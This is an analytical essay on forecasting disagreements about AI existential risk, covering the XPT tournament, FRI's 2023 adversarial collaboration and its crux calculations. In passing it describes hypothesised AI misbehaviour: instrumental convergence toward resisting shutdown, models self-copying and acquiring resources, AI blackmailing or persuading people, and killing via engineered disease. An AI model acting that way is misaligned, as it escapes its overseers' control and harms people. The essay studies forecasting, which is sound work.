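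The organisers paid separately for persuasion, giving cash to the participants whose teammates voted their comments and explanations the most useful. The recruitment notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked for explanations that would change people's views "in the right direction". On the long-run questions, however, only the other participants could judge which direction was right.

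### Who took part

The tournament had 169 participants: 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary swaps these figures in its introduction, but its table shows that 88 superforecasters answered the questions on AI risk.

The organisers recruited experts through university departments, research laboratories and organisations that work on existential risk, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest. Two analysts assessed their publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. The final group included 32 specialists in AI, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, and 15 people who studied long-run risks in general. Some were well-published researchers from leading AI laboratories, and others were graduate students or worked at think tanks.

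About 42 per cent of the experts said they had attended a meetup of EA, the movement whose judgement was in question, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Going to a meetup is a weak tie, and the figure covers all 80 experts, not just the AI specialists. But 44 per cent of the experts had also spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work directly related to existential risk, compared with 11 per cent of the superforecasters, so many of the experts had already decided that these risks deserved their time.

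### What they forecast

The table gives each group's median forecast for 2100. For a particular risk, "experts" means specialists in that field, and for the totals it means all the experts.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
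| Extinction caused by nuclear war | about 0.5% | 0.074% |
| Extinction from natural causes, such as an asteroid | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The two groups gave almost the same answer on natural extinction, where geological history provides some evidence of how often such events happen, and differed most about dangers with no such record. The relative gap on AI extinction was smaller for later dates. The AI experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about 37 times for 2050, and about 8 times for 2100. Forecasts of such small probabilities are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that the groups disagreed partly about when AI would become dangerous.

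Like Ord, superforecasters still ranked AI as the most likely cause of human extinction among the risks they considered, but they disagreed with him about other risks. Ord thought engineered pandemics were about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe this century, while the superforecasters thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. The tournament included some questions about disease, such as whether the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. But the organisers waited until a single survey afterwards to ask how likely pathogens were to cause a catastrophe or extinction, because their funders worried the question could spread dangerous information.

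The organisers also asked how people would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI. Superforecasters put nuclear war first only when asked, after the tournament, how they would spend $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything. People who thought extinction from AI unlikely still thought it deserved more resources, which supports the movement's priorities more than its estimates of the risk.

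### How little they moved

The organisers had expected argument to bring the forecasts together. Avital Morris, writing with FRI, reported that on the most divisive questions, such as extinction from AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. In *Forecasting existential risks*, the main report on the tournament, Karger (2023) called the convergence "minimal" and asked why the two groups had influenced each other so little.

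Discussion did sometimes change forecasts. The experts' initial forecasts for the cost of the most expensive AI training run were well above the superforecasters'. After discussion, the experts lowered theirs and the superforecasters raised theirs slightly. The final medians for 2024 were about $65 million for the experts and $35 million for the superforecasters, and both appear to have been too low. The experts were apparently closer before the discussion, so agreement between the groups would not have proved that either was reasoning well.

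### Thin engagement

Several participants thought the debate had been too shallow to change anyone's mind. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who worried more about AI than most, complained that the organisers encouraged people to spread their attention widely across 59 questions. He wanted to concentrate on a few central questions, such as when unaligned AI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would surpass human ability. His account reached a wide audience through Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten.

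One participant recalled that by the time experts and superforecasters met, people had been working for months and no longer had to post in the discussions. Others found written comments a poor way to explore such complicated disagreements and wanted calls. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Another participant reported that only about a third of their team joined the discussion, and that one member believed humanity could not die out unless God chose to end the world. Someone else had a better experience and thought the best discussions came late.

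If thin engagement explains the result, the experts' failure to change their views is little evidence that they were closed-minded, because many of them never faced a serious challenge. But McCluskey also thought discussion had reached sharply diminishing returns after a couple of weeks, so a longer tournament in the same format might not have helped. FRI tested a more intensive format the next year.

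### Weak arguments and old habits

McCluskey had little respect for the arguments on either side. He thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he saw only a small fraction of the participants. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was another round of hype. They remembered that AI had disappointed people for decades, and that the internet had raised economic growth less than its enthusiasts predicted. One person doubted that a machine could ever understand cause and effect until McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed a mathematical theory of causation.

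Alexander, who put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, was unimpressed by these objections. He suspected that many participants had never encountered the arguments for AI risk before, and that a few months of discussion among dozens of other questions were not enough to absorb them. On this account, the experts were right to keep their estimates, because outsiders can correct a group's shared mistake only if they understand the subject well enough to see it.

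McCluskey also made an admission that helps the critics. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent AI progress was hype, and he was unprepared to explain why they were wrong. This is milder than groupthink in Janis's sense, because he did not describe pressure to agree or suppressing his own doubts. His admission does not show that the doubters were right, and he believes that later progress supported him, but a community whose members rarely meet informed skeptics will be bad at answering them.

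Doubts about AI progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070. Among respondents, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' rose from 2 per cent to 6 per cent. The experts' figure was still six times as high, down from about nine times. The groups also differed greatly on economic growth. AI experts gave a 25 per cent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3 per cent.

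Much of the remaining disagreement was about what people would do once powerful AI existed. Sceptics argued that governments would regulate it, that nobody would hand it critical systems, and that humans would fight back. They also thought killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI system would gain little by hunting them down. Worried participants answered that companies would hand over control because it was efficient, that safety research was falling behind, and that an AI system might need to succeed only once. They suggested ways an AI system could kill people, including engineered diseases and attacks on supply chains.

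Some of these disagreements come from different habits of reasoning. Superforecasters usually start with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and adjust it for the details of the case. This works well for elections and epidemics. For a technology without precedent, the answer depends on the comparison a person chooses. AI looks manageable to someone who compares it with the internet, and much less so to someone who compares it with the arrival of a more intelligent species. Alexander noticed that both groups gave sensible answers to questions with good historical data and disagreed only about events that had never happened.

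This explanation leaves both groups open to the charge of groupthink. Superforecasters share a method and a small social world. They scored better than experts on reciprocal scoring, but Hadshar points out that this was only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups predicted experts about equally well. The superforecasters may have had an advantage because they had spent years discussing forecasts with one another. The agreement of the 89 superforecasters, like that of the experts, is therefore weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

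### Incentives and confirmation

Critics of the tournament suspected that money had distorted the forecasts, since nobody can win a prize if humanity is extinct. Alexander thought this a poor explanation because most of the rewards were for other things, such as good arguments, short-run accuracy and predicting other people's answers. He also doubted that anyone would adjust a tiny probability to protect their reputation. By Bayes' theorem, humanity's survival to 2100 would favour someone who gave extinction a 0.38 per cent chance over someone who gave it 3 per cent by a factor of only about 1.03.

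The weakness of this feedback may be the problem, however. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) argued in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, that people look for evidence that confirms what they already think when there is little risk that events will embarrass them. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated other people's long-run forecasts of AI risk.

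The most worried participants' overestimate of how widely their view was shared is the closest thing to direct evidence of groupthink that the organisers measured. People who overestimate agreement have less reason to check their views, and Janis described groups that mistake silence for agreement. But people in general tend to assume that others think as they do, so the overestimate might have nothing to do with EA or AI safety. The finding also applies only to the most worried participants, not to the experts as a whole.

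A related result looks worse for the experts. The five AI experts who best predicted other participants' forecasts, as measured by reciprocal scores, gave a median probability of 0.24 per cent to extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 3 per cent for the AI experts as a whole. But five people is a very small sample, and experts with low estimates may find it easier to guess the superforecasters' low numbers.

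Karger compared the third of participants who worried most about AI with the third who worried least, and found little difference between their short-run forecasts, so the outcomes could do little to show which side was right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found that experts and superforecasters were similarly accurate overall on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so neither group's accuracy gave the other a reason to defer to it.

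### Borrowed numbers

The organisers gave participants background material that listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk. A reader of the report noticed that four of them were exactly 5 per cent, and suggested that the experts had stayed close to a number they had just seen. Presentation can strongly affect such estimates. In a survey of the general public, the median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5 per cent to about 1 in 15 million when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples.

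A member of FRI's staff thought the effect was probably smaller in the tournament, because most experts already had a view and superforecasters are used to thinking in probabilities. The examples could also have lowered estimates. A participant who put the risk of extinction from AI at 22 per cent suspected that others treated Ord's 10 per cent as the most extreme respectable opinion and did not want to exceed it.

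If the experts did rely on these figures, the critics' complaint about deference is somewhat stronger. Several of the earlier estimates came from people in or near EA, so an expert who started from them and adjusted slightly would have repeated part of the community's opinion, perhaps without realising it. The 3 per cent median would then reflect less independent judgement than you would expect from the number of experts. This could have happened even though everyone first forecast alone, because they all had the same material.

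### Who chose to join

Selection is the explanation most relevant to the groupthink charge. An expert who spends dozens of hours forecasting the end of humanity probably takes the possibility seriously. One EA Forum commenter suggested that joining was also a stranger choice for an expert than for a superforecaster, who already enjoys tournaments. The experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to unorthodox ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone. If so, the gap between the groups partly reflects how the organisers found their experts, and a random sample of AI researchers might have given forecasts closer to those of the superforecasters.

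Karger also saw selection effects in other directions. Three superforecasters told him they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks, and the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce them. The superforecasters in the tournament may therefore have been more worried than superforecasters in general, and the experts less worried than some of their colleagues. He was less concerned about bias among the experts, because their estimates resembled those in earlier expert surveys. But those surveys may be biased too, since worried researchers may be more willing to answer questions about extinction.

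EA ties cannot easily explain the whole gap. Nuclear specialists also put the chance of extinction from nuclear war about seven times as high as superforecasters did, and nuclear war has never been EA's main concern. People who spend their careers studying a danger may overrate it, or may know something that generalists don't. Comparing AI experts who had attended an EA meetup with those who had not would be a more direct test, although with 32 people the result would be very uncertain.

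### Alexander's own estimate

Alexander admitted the tournament was awkward for him. He usually defends disagreeing with experts on the grounds that they have bad incentives or do not understand probability, and neither seemed to apply here. He considered whether the forecasts were out of date, since participants had made them before OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. But he pointed out that most participants had already expected AGI by 2100 and had disagreed mainly about whether it would cause a disaster.

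Alexander considered two ways of responding. Under what he called the inside view, a person reports whatever probability still seems right after hearing that the experts disagree. Under the outside view, a person remembers how foolish others look when they reject expert opinion on vaccines, and defers to the experts. McCluskey's description of the debate pushed Alexander towards the inside view, because he had already heard and rejected the sceptics' arguments. He lowered his estimate from 33 per cent to between 20 and 25, still more than 50 times the superforecasters' median. He joked that the participants had set the example, since each group had seen the other's estimates and barely changed its own.

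## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

FRI borrowed the format of its next study, adversarial collaboration, from psychology. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the name. He disliked the usual academic dispute, in which one side publishes a critique, the other publishes a reply and nobody concedes anything. He proposed that opponents design a study together, with a neutral arbiter if they needed one, and agree in advance what each result would mean. He tried this on several of his own disputes. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had done something similar in the 1980s, when they jointly designed experiments to find out why they had reached opposite conclusions about whether people work harder towards goals they have helped to set.

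Adversarial collaboration seldom converts anyone. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) surveyed 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects, mostly in the social sciences. About 34 per cent said that beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody reported that the results had favoured the other side, and five complained that their opponents had not moved far enough. One participant said that people "don't seem to change their minds much" but become a little more open-minded.

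Even these figures may make the method look more effective than it is, because everyone who answered came from a project that had been published or was close to it, and they described their changes of mind from memory. But small changes of mind can be reasonable. Arbiters told Isch and colleagues that the results usually showed each side to be partly right, in which case neither had much reason to give way.

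Some other adversarial collaborations could end with an experiment. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's project disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which no experiment can settle, so they had to look for nearer-term events that would change their minds.

### Twenty-two people and eight weeks

Open Philanthropy funded the study, which ran in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, which FRI published in March 2024, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues explain that they wanted to follow up on criticisms of the XPT. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never digested the arguments for AI risk. Others suspected that the experts spent too much time with people who shared their worldview and too little with thoughtful sceptics. The suspicion about the experts is a mild form of the groupthink charge, so the explanation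 is direct evidence that FRI meant to test something close to that charge. A peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

FRI recruited 11 sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1 per cent in the XPT and had given good reasons. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe above 10 per cent. Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the first concerned participants, and FRI then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at organisations such as Rethink Priorities and Epoch. Several of the concerned group had good forecasting records.

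The sceptics began by reading Holden Karnofsky's "Most Important Century" essays, which argue that AI could make this century decisive for humanity, and other material that Open Philanthropy's staff had recommended. Most of them also attended three question sessions with AI risk experts from DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The concerned group did not get equivalent instruction in the sceptics' case. Both groups argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other side. Each caller had to summarise the other's view before the two looked for the cruxes of their disagreement. FRI's staff moderated about 35 of these calls, each an hour long.

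FRI paid participants by the hour and let them choose how much to work, between 3 and 10 hours a week. The median sceptic worked 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31.

The collaboration defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which, for at least a million years, either the world population stayed below one million or annual world output stayed below $1 trillion. Like the XPT's definitions, this leaves out a future in which AI rules over a large and prosperous human population.

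### Small changes, mostly for other reasons

The concerned group's median forecast fell from 25 per cent to 20, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 per cent to 0.12. But the sceptics' average fell from 0.54 per cent to 0.46, because the four who lowered their forecasts did so by more in total than the five who raised theirs.

The concerned group's forecast fell by five points, the only sizeable change, and few of its members credited this to the sceptics. Six lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six cited the reaction of governments and the public after OpenAI released GPT-4, just before the study began. One of the three halved an estimate of 60 per cent, partly because slowing or stopping AI research now looked more feasible. A fourth had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that people would survive, and a fifth gave no reason. The sixth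 had learned more about how often other species died out after humans arrived. This is the only reason given that sounds like the result of an argument.

Half the group revised their beliefs within eight weeks, which counts against the idea that worried researchers cannot do so. But they were responding to news they had all followed rather than to arguments from the people FRI had paid to disagree with them.

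Rosenberg and colleagues considered four possible explanations for the remaining gap: the two sides had not understood each other, they expected different things to happen by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they disagreed about something more basic than AI.

### Whether they understood each other

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the lists largely matched. Both groups knew that the sceptics thought extinction required many things to go wrong, that killing everyone would be hard, and that the case for risk was mostly theoretical. Both knew that the concerned group relied on the speed of recent progress, the difficulty of aligning AI with human values, and "instrumental convergence". Instrumental convergence is the idea that a capable system will try to gather resources and avoid being shut down, because both would help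 it achieve almost any final goal.

A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on the EA Forum noticed that the sceptics, when summarising the concerned group's case, left out one of its listed arguments, that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' own first argument was the reverse, that extinction is unlikely because it requires many things to go wrong. Both arguments treat an outcome as unlikely if it needs many separate events, so the conclusion depends heavily on which outcome people take as the default. However, Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who put the point this way.

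Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate", which seems right because their own researchers judged how well the lists matched and did not ask participants whether they felt understood by the other side. Most participants were satisfied with their opponents, though three of the concerned group were dissatisfied or worse, compared with one sceptic. After eight weeks of conversation, the participant whom FRI called Blake (all the names are aliases) still listed, among the best arguments for a low risk, that the concerned group "spends too much time in silos that lack ideological diversity".

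### What a crux is worth

Participants and staff came up with about 250 possible cruxes. FRI asked for quick forecasts on 33 of them, taking about ten minutes each, and more careful forecasts on four, taking about an hour each. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if it happened. FRI then calculated the probability of catastrophe if the event did not happen. It could do this because the two probabilities of catastrophe, weighted by the chance that the event would or would not happen, must average to the participant's current forecast.

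To compare the questions, FRI used a measure called value of information (VOI), which is how much a person should expect an answer to change their forecast. Let p be someone's present probability of catastrophe, c the chance that the event happens, q₁ their probability of catastrophe if it does and q₀ their probability if it does not. FRI's published figures follow from this formula, with logarithms to base ten:

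VOI = c × K(q₁, p) + (1 − c) × K(q₀, p)

K(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

K measures how far the forecast moves from p to q. FRI used logarithms because it thought a change from 0.1 per cent to 0.2 per cent often matters more than one from 15 per cent to 18 per cent. The formula weights the size of each possible change by its probability. An event that would change the forecast a lot but almost certainly won't happen may therefore be worth less than a likelier event that would change it only a little.

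FRI's data and code release, *adversarial collab*, includes an example of a question with no informational value. Eve, a sceptic, gave a 15 per cent chance that a cybersecurity breach would kill or injure at least 100 people before 2030. She gave a 3 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe, and that estimate would not change whether or not such a breach happened. In the formula, q₁, q₀ and p are therefore all 0.03, so every fraction equals 1 and its logarithm is zero, which makes the question's value zero.

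A more useful question was whether, by the end of 2030, METR or a similar group would conclude that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside the laboratory. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Yael, in the concerned group, put the chance of such a conclusion at 31.5 per cent. Her probability of catastrophe was 22.9 per cent, and it would rise to 30.5 per cent if METR found these abilities and fall to 19.4 per cent if it did not.

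For Yael, K is about 0.0066 if the answer is yes and 0.0016 if it is no. The question's value is the average of these, weighted by 0.315 and 0.685 respectively, which is about 0.0032. Learning for certain whether AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100 would be worth 0.234 to Yael on the same measure. The METR question was worth about 1.4 per cent as much, which was enough to put it among the concerned group's top five.

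Six questions had no value for the median person in either group. They included whether American economic growth would average at least 4 per cent a year until 2030, whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before deployment, and whether AI would divide Democrats from Republicans. People often argue about these topics, but participants thought they would learn little about extinction risk from the answers. Some of the questions may have been badly worded. Both groups cared about instrumental convergence, for instance, but one question depended on published demonstrations that several participants thought would be too easy to produce.

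The table shows what the median member of each group said about some of the more informative questions.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event (concerned / sceptics) | Probability of catastrophe if it happens | Probability if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds the dangerous abilities | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| The median XPT superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
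| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
| Experts agree on a solution to alignment that should work in principle | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |

Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person, but the table shows how little the two groups' uncertainties overlapped. Solving alignment in principle would remove most of the concerned group's fear but would not change the median sceptic's view. The sceptics wanted to see real harm or misbehaviour, such as an AI system swinging an election on its own or developers shutting one down because it had sought power. Research that answered one group's questions would often not change the other group's views.

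### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

VOI applies to one person. For two people who disagree, FRI used value of discrimination (VOD), which is how much an answer should be expected to reduce their disagreement. It measures disagreement, D, by multiplying the gap between their probabilities, a and b, by the gap between the logarithms of their odds:

D = (a − b) × [log(a/(1 − a)) − log(b/(1 − b))]

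VOD = D now − [c × D if the event happens + (1 − c) × D if it does not]

The two people usually disagree about c as well, so FRI multiplied their odds on the event together and took the square root. A positive VOD means they should end up closer together, and a negative one means further apart.

FRI calculated this for all 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The METR question was the best crux for 49 pairs, with its quick and careful versions counted together, and no other question was best for more than seven. When the pairs are ranked by the share of their disagreement that the careful version would remove, Yael and Blake are the median pair. Blake thought the event had a 15 per cent chance of happening.

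| | Yael | Blake | Gap in probability | Gap in log odds | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 22.9% | 0.20% | 0.227 | 2.17 | 0.493 |
| If METR finds the abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 0.303 | 2.30 | 0.696 |
| If it does not | 19.4% | 0.196% | 0.192 | 2.09 | 0.401 |

Yael's odds on the event are 0.460 and Blake's are 0.176. The square root of their product is 0.285, or a probability of 22.2 per cent. Their expected disagreement after the answer is therefore 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466. This is 0.026, or just over 5 per cent, less than now. Rosenberg and colleagues express this reduction as a fall from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. A plain average of the two gaps in probability gives about 21.7, so Yael and Blake should be roughly one point closer after the question is answered.

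If METR finds the abilities, the two will disagree more than they do now, because Yael will become much more worried and Blake hardly at all. They will converge only if METR finds nothing and Yael becomes less worried. Most pairs did not expect to converge on a middle view. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, but only to 1 per cent. The median sceptic gave that finding a 1 per cent chance.

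The effect is so small because nobody can reasonably expect their own forecast to move in a particular direction. If Yael expected the next seven years to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. The average gap between her and Blake therefore stays at 22.7 points if she is right that the event has a 31.5 per cent chance, and falls to about 20.9 if Blake is right that it has a 15 per cent chance. The question brings them together, on average, only to the extent that Yael has overestimated the chance of these abilities appearing.

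For comparison, FRI made up an example of a nearly perfect crux. Alice thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that AI will cause extinction, and Bob thinks there is a 40 per cent chance. Both put the chance of extinction at 90 per cent if AI transforms the economy by 2030, and think extinction very unlikely otherwise. Alice gives that transformation a 1 per cent chance and Bob gives it 44. They disagree almost entirely about whether one event will happen, so finding out would remove more than 99 per cent of their disagreement. Yael and Blake disagree mainly about what the event would mean.

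A forecast of 0.1 per cent also limits how much a sceptic can expect to learn. Someone at that figure cannot consistently put the chance of later going above 1 per cent at more than 10 per cent. The year 2030 is early in a period that runs to 2100. FRI's figure of 5 per cent is for a single question. Because FRI asked about one event at a time, it does not know how far the sceptics would move if several alarming things happened together, though they might move further. The figure also varied a lot between pairs. The same question should remove 23 per cent of the disagreement between Riley, who was concerned and gave METR's finding a 55 per cent chance, and Flint, a sceptic who gave it 1 per cent.

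Participants also drew opposite conclusions from the same event. Some in the concerned group would be reassured if METR found dangerous abilities by 2030, because it would show that the tests worked and might prompt governments to act. Ten of the 22 participants thought a catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in some year before 2070, eight thought it would be less likely, and four thought such growth would make no difference. Both the concerned group and the sceptics were divided on this. The median estimate of the chance of such growth was 43 per cent in the concerned group and 2 per cent among the sceptics, and every member of the concerned group gave it a higher chance than any sceptic did.

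### Waiting for one's own side

For each group, the most valuable question that would be answered by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was about the superforecasters' median, and the concerned group's was about the alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah.

This could look like the deference that critics complain about. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that people may follow their peers because they want to agree with them, or because they assume something must have happened to change careful people's minds. FRI thinks the second explanation is more likely. It would also explain why these questions beat the others, since a single event is only one piece of evidence, while an informed person's opinion in 2030 will reflect the events of the previous seven years.

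But the groups trusted different people. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have adjusted their forecasts at all if those researchers became much less worried. A participant called Gus said the researchers seemed to think very differently from him and had not convinced him so far, so he was not sure a change in their views should affect his. This question was therefore the most likely to push the groups further apart, increasing the median pair's disagreement by about 10 per cent. The concerned group gave superforecasters some weight, but much less than it gave the five researchers.

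On this evidence, the concerned group listened to the other side slightly more than the sceptics did. The complaint about deference still has some support, because the concerned group would lower its forecasts sharply if three of the same five researchers halved theirs. The complaint applies equally to superforecasters who are waiting for other superforecasters to change their forecasts.

### The next thousand years

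At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over a longer period. The outcomes were extinction caused by AI, whether through misuse, by intention or by accident; the human population falling by more than half; and a collapse in wellbeing, with people rating their lives below 4 out of 10 on average. These are the medians for when at least one such outcome would occur.

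| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in those thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The sceptics' figures add up to more than 100 per cent because each is a separate median. The concerned group gave a 40 per cent chance of a bad outcome over the whole thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30 per cent. Rosenberg and colleagues take this as substantial evidence that the groups disagree less about the long run.

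The wider definition seems to have narrowed the gap between the groups more than the longer period did. At the end of the study, the concerned group's median probability for an existential catastrophe by 2100 was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times as high, and extending the period to a thousand years reduced the ratio to about 1.3. The sceptics evidently thought that AI could do enormous harm this century without wiping out humanity.

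When FRI asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60 per cent of people within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent. The sceptics' doubts about extinction therefore did not rest only on the assumption that a few people would survive on remote islands. Most of what they feared by 2100 must have been less deadly, such as a large drop in wellbeing because people misused AI, which they thought slightly more likely than the concerned group did.

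The similarity of the two groups' totals, 30 and 40 per cent, is also weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has a track record of predicting events as far off as the year 3000. People who know very little about a question tend to avoid probabilities near zero or 100 per cent, and this alone could have produced both totals.

FRI also asked both groups when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the 11 sceptics said never. But both groups gave about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work by 2100.

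The sceptics gave reasons for expecting centuries between the two. They thought some important tasks would still need people, much as unusual road situations had delayed self-driving cars. They expected robots to lag behind software, and they doubted that AI could learn enough from text. They gave a 20 per cent chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, because of its cost or by agreement, compared with 4 per cent in the concerned group. The concerned group replied that AI able to do AI research would speed up its own development and could act in the physical world by paying, persuading or blackmailing humans.

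### Different starting points

The last of the four explanations is that the two groups had different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from what can happen when a more intelligent species arrives, as when humans wiped out large mammals on most continents without specifically intending to. The sceptics also distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps, which the concerned group was willing to rely on.

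Readers on the EA Forum disagreed about how to interpret this difference. One objected that it is a difference in worldview only if the concerned group also trusts such arguments on other subjects. If the group makes an exception for AI, this may be special pleading for an idea its members are attached to. Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions themselves. A sceptic can point out that nothing like an AI catastrophe has ever happened, while someone who expects a break with the past needs a theory to explain why it will come. This is a good reason not to treat a taste for theory as a personality trait. A third commenter replied that this explanation does not make the theories more reliable, since long arguments about the future have usually turned out to be wrong.

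The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) also raised the possibility that the two groups differed in personality. The sceptics met deadlines more often and answered emails more fully, which suggested that they were more conscientious, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences. FRI did not measure either trait.

### Whose failure was it?

The commenter who distrusted long arguments thought the study was bad news for people who worry about AI. If an argument does not sway intelligent people chosen for their record of good predictions, he wrote, that is "an extremely strong signal" that it is not good enough. He added that AI safety researchers have a reason to overrate their case, because if they are right they are among the most important people who have ever lived, whereas a superforecaster who raised an estimate from 0.1 per cent to 2 per cent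 would lose almost nothing. He would have thought differently about the study if the superforecasters had all risen to 1 or 2 per cent.

The way FRI chose its sceptics makes the signal weaker than he thought. It picked people whose forecasts were still below 1 per cent in the XPT, a tournament where others had already spent months trying to persuade them. A superforecaster whom the XPT had made more worried could not have joined the sceptics. The study therefore measured how persuasive the arguments were to people who had already resisted them, not to superforecasters in general.

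The superforecasters had also earned their reputation on short questions, open for an average of 214 days in one comparison that Rosenberg and colleagues cite. Assuming that little will change earns good scores over such short periods, but it would also make a forecaster slow to recognise a real break with the past. Some of the sceptics' forecasts are also hard to defend on any evidence. One sceptic, Claire, put the probability of an existential catastrophe at one in a billion, which would be bold even for a well-understood risk.

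Still, the sceptics read the other side's essays, questioned its experts, worked more than twice as many hours and could repeat its arguments, so it is hard to claim they were unmoved because nobody had explained the problem to them. The failure to persuade them should make someone who relies on the theoretical case less confident, though how much less depends on how far they trust a short-run record.

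The sceptics did not persuade the concerned group either, and the concerned group spent less time on the project. A person who spends 31 hours on a debate may have been less willing to listen than one who spends 80, or may have heard most of the objections in previous years. FRI could not tell which was the case. It recorded total hours, which for the sceptics included reading the concerned group's material and writing longer explanations.

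Open Philanthropy's role raises a similar doubt. Its staff recommended or approved the people who would argue its side, and its money paid everyone. Choosing advocates this way makes sense if the aim is to hear the best case for concern, because critics of the XPT had complained that the experts there were weak. But it is a poor way to sample the opinions of AI researchers, and the 20 per cent median does not show how common that view is. FRI reported that superforecasters put the risk at about one in a thousand after eight weeks with Open Philanthropy's chosen advocates, so the funder did not buy a flattering result. Nick Beckstead and Holden Karnofsky, whose own estimates of the risk were much higher, were among those who commented on the report.

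A few sceptics thought the disagreement over probabilities mattered less than it seemed. One of them, Gus, said that for his side "a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought the right policy was the same whether the chance that most of humanity would die was 1 per cent or 25 per cent, since both were far too high. If so, the two groups could agree about what to do without agreeing about how likely disaster was.

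### Agreement without probabilities

Two rival essays later led to an attempt at that kind of agreement. In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. That month the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will spread through the economy gradually, as electricity did. Their newsletter of the same name has a section on why it is hard to find middle ground between the two.

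In November 2025 both sides published a joint essay in Asterisk, a magazine with roots in effective altruism. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) list 11 claims that they all accept. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought them together and wrote the first draft, and the others revised it until it represented their views.

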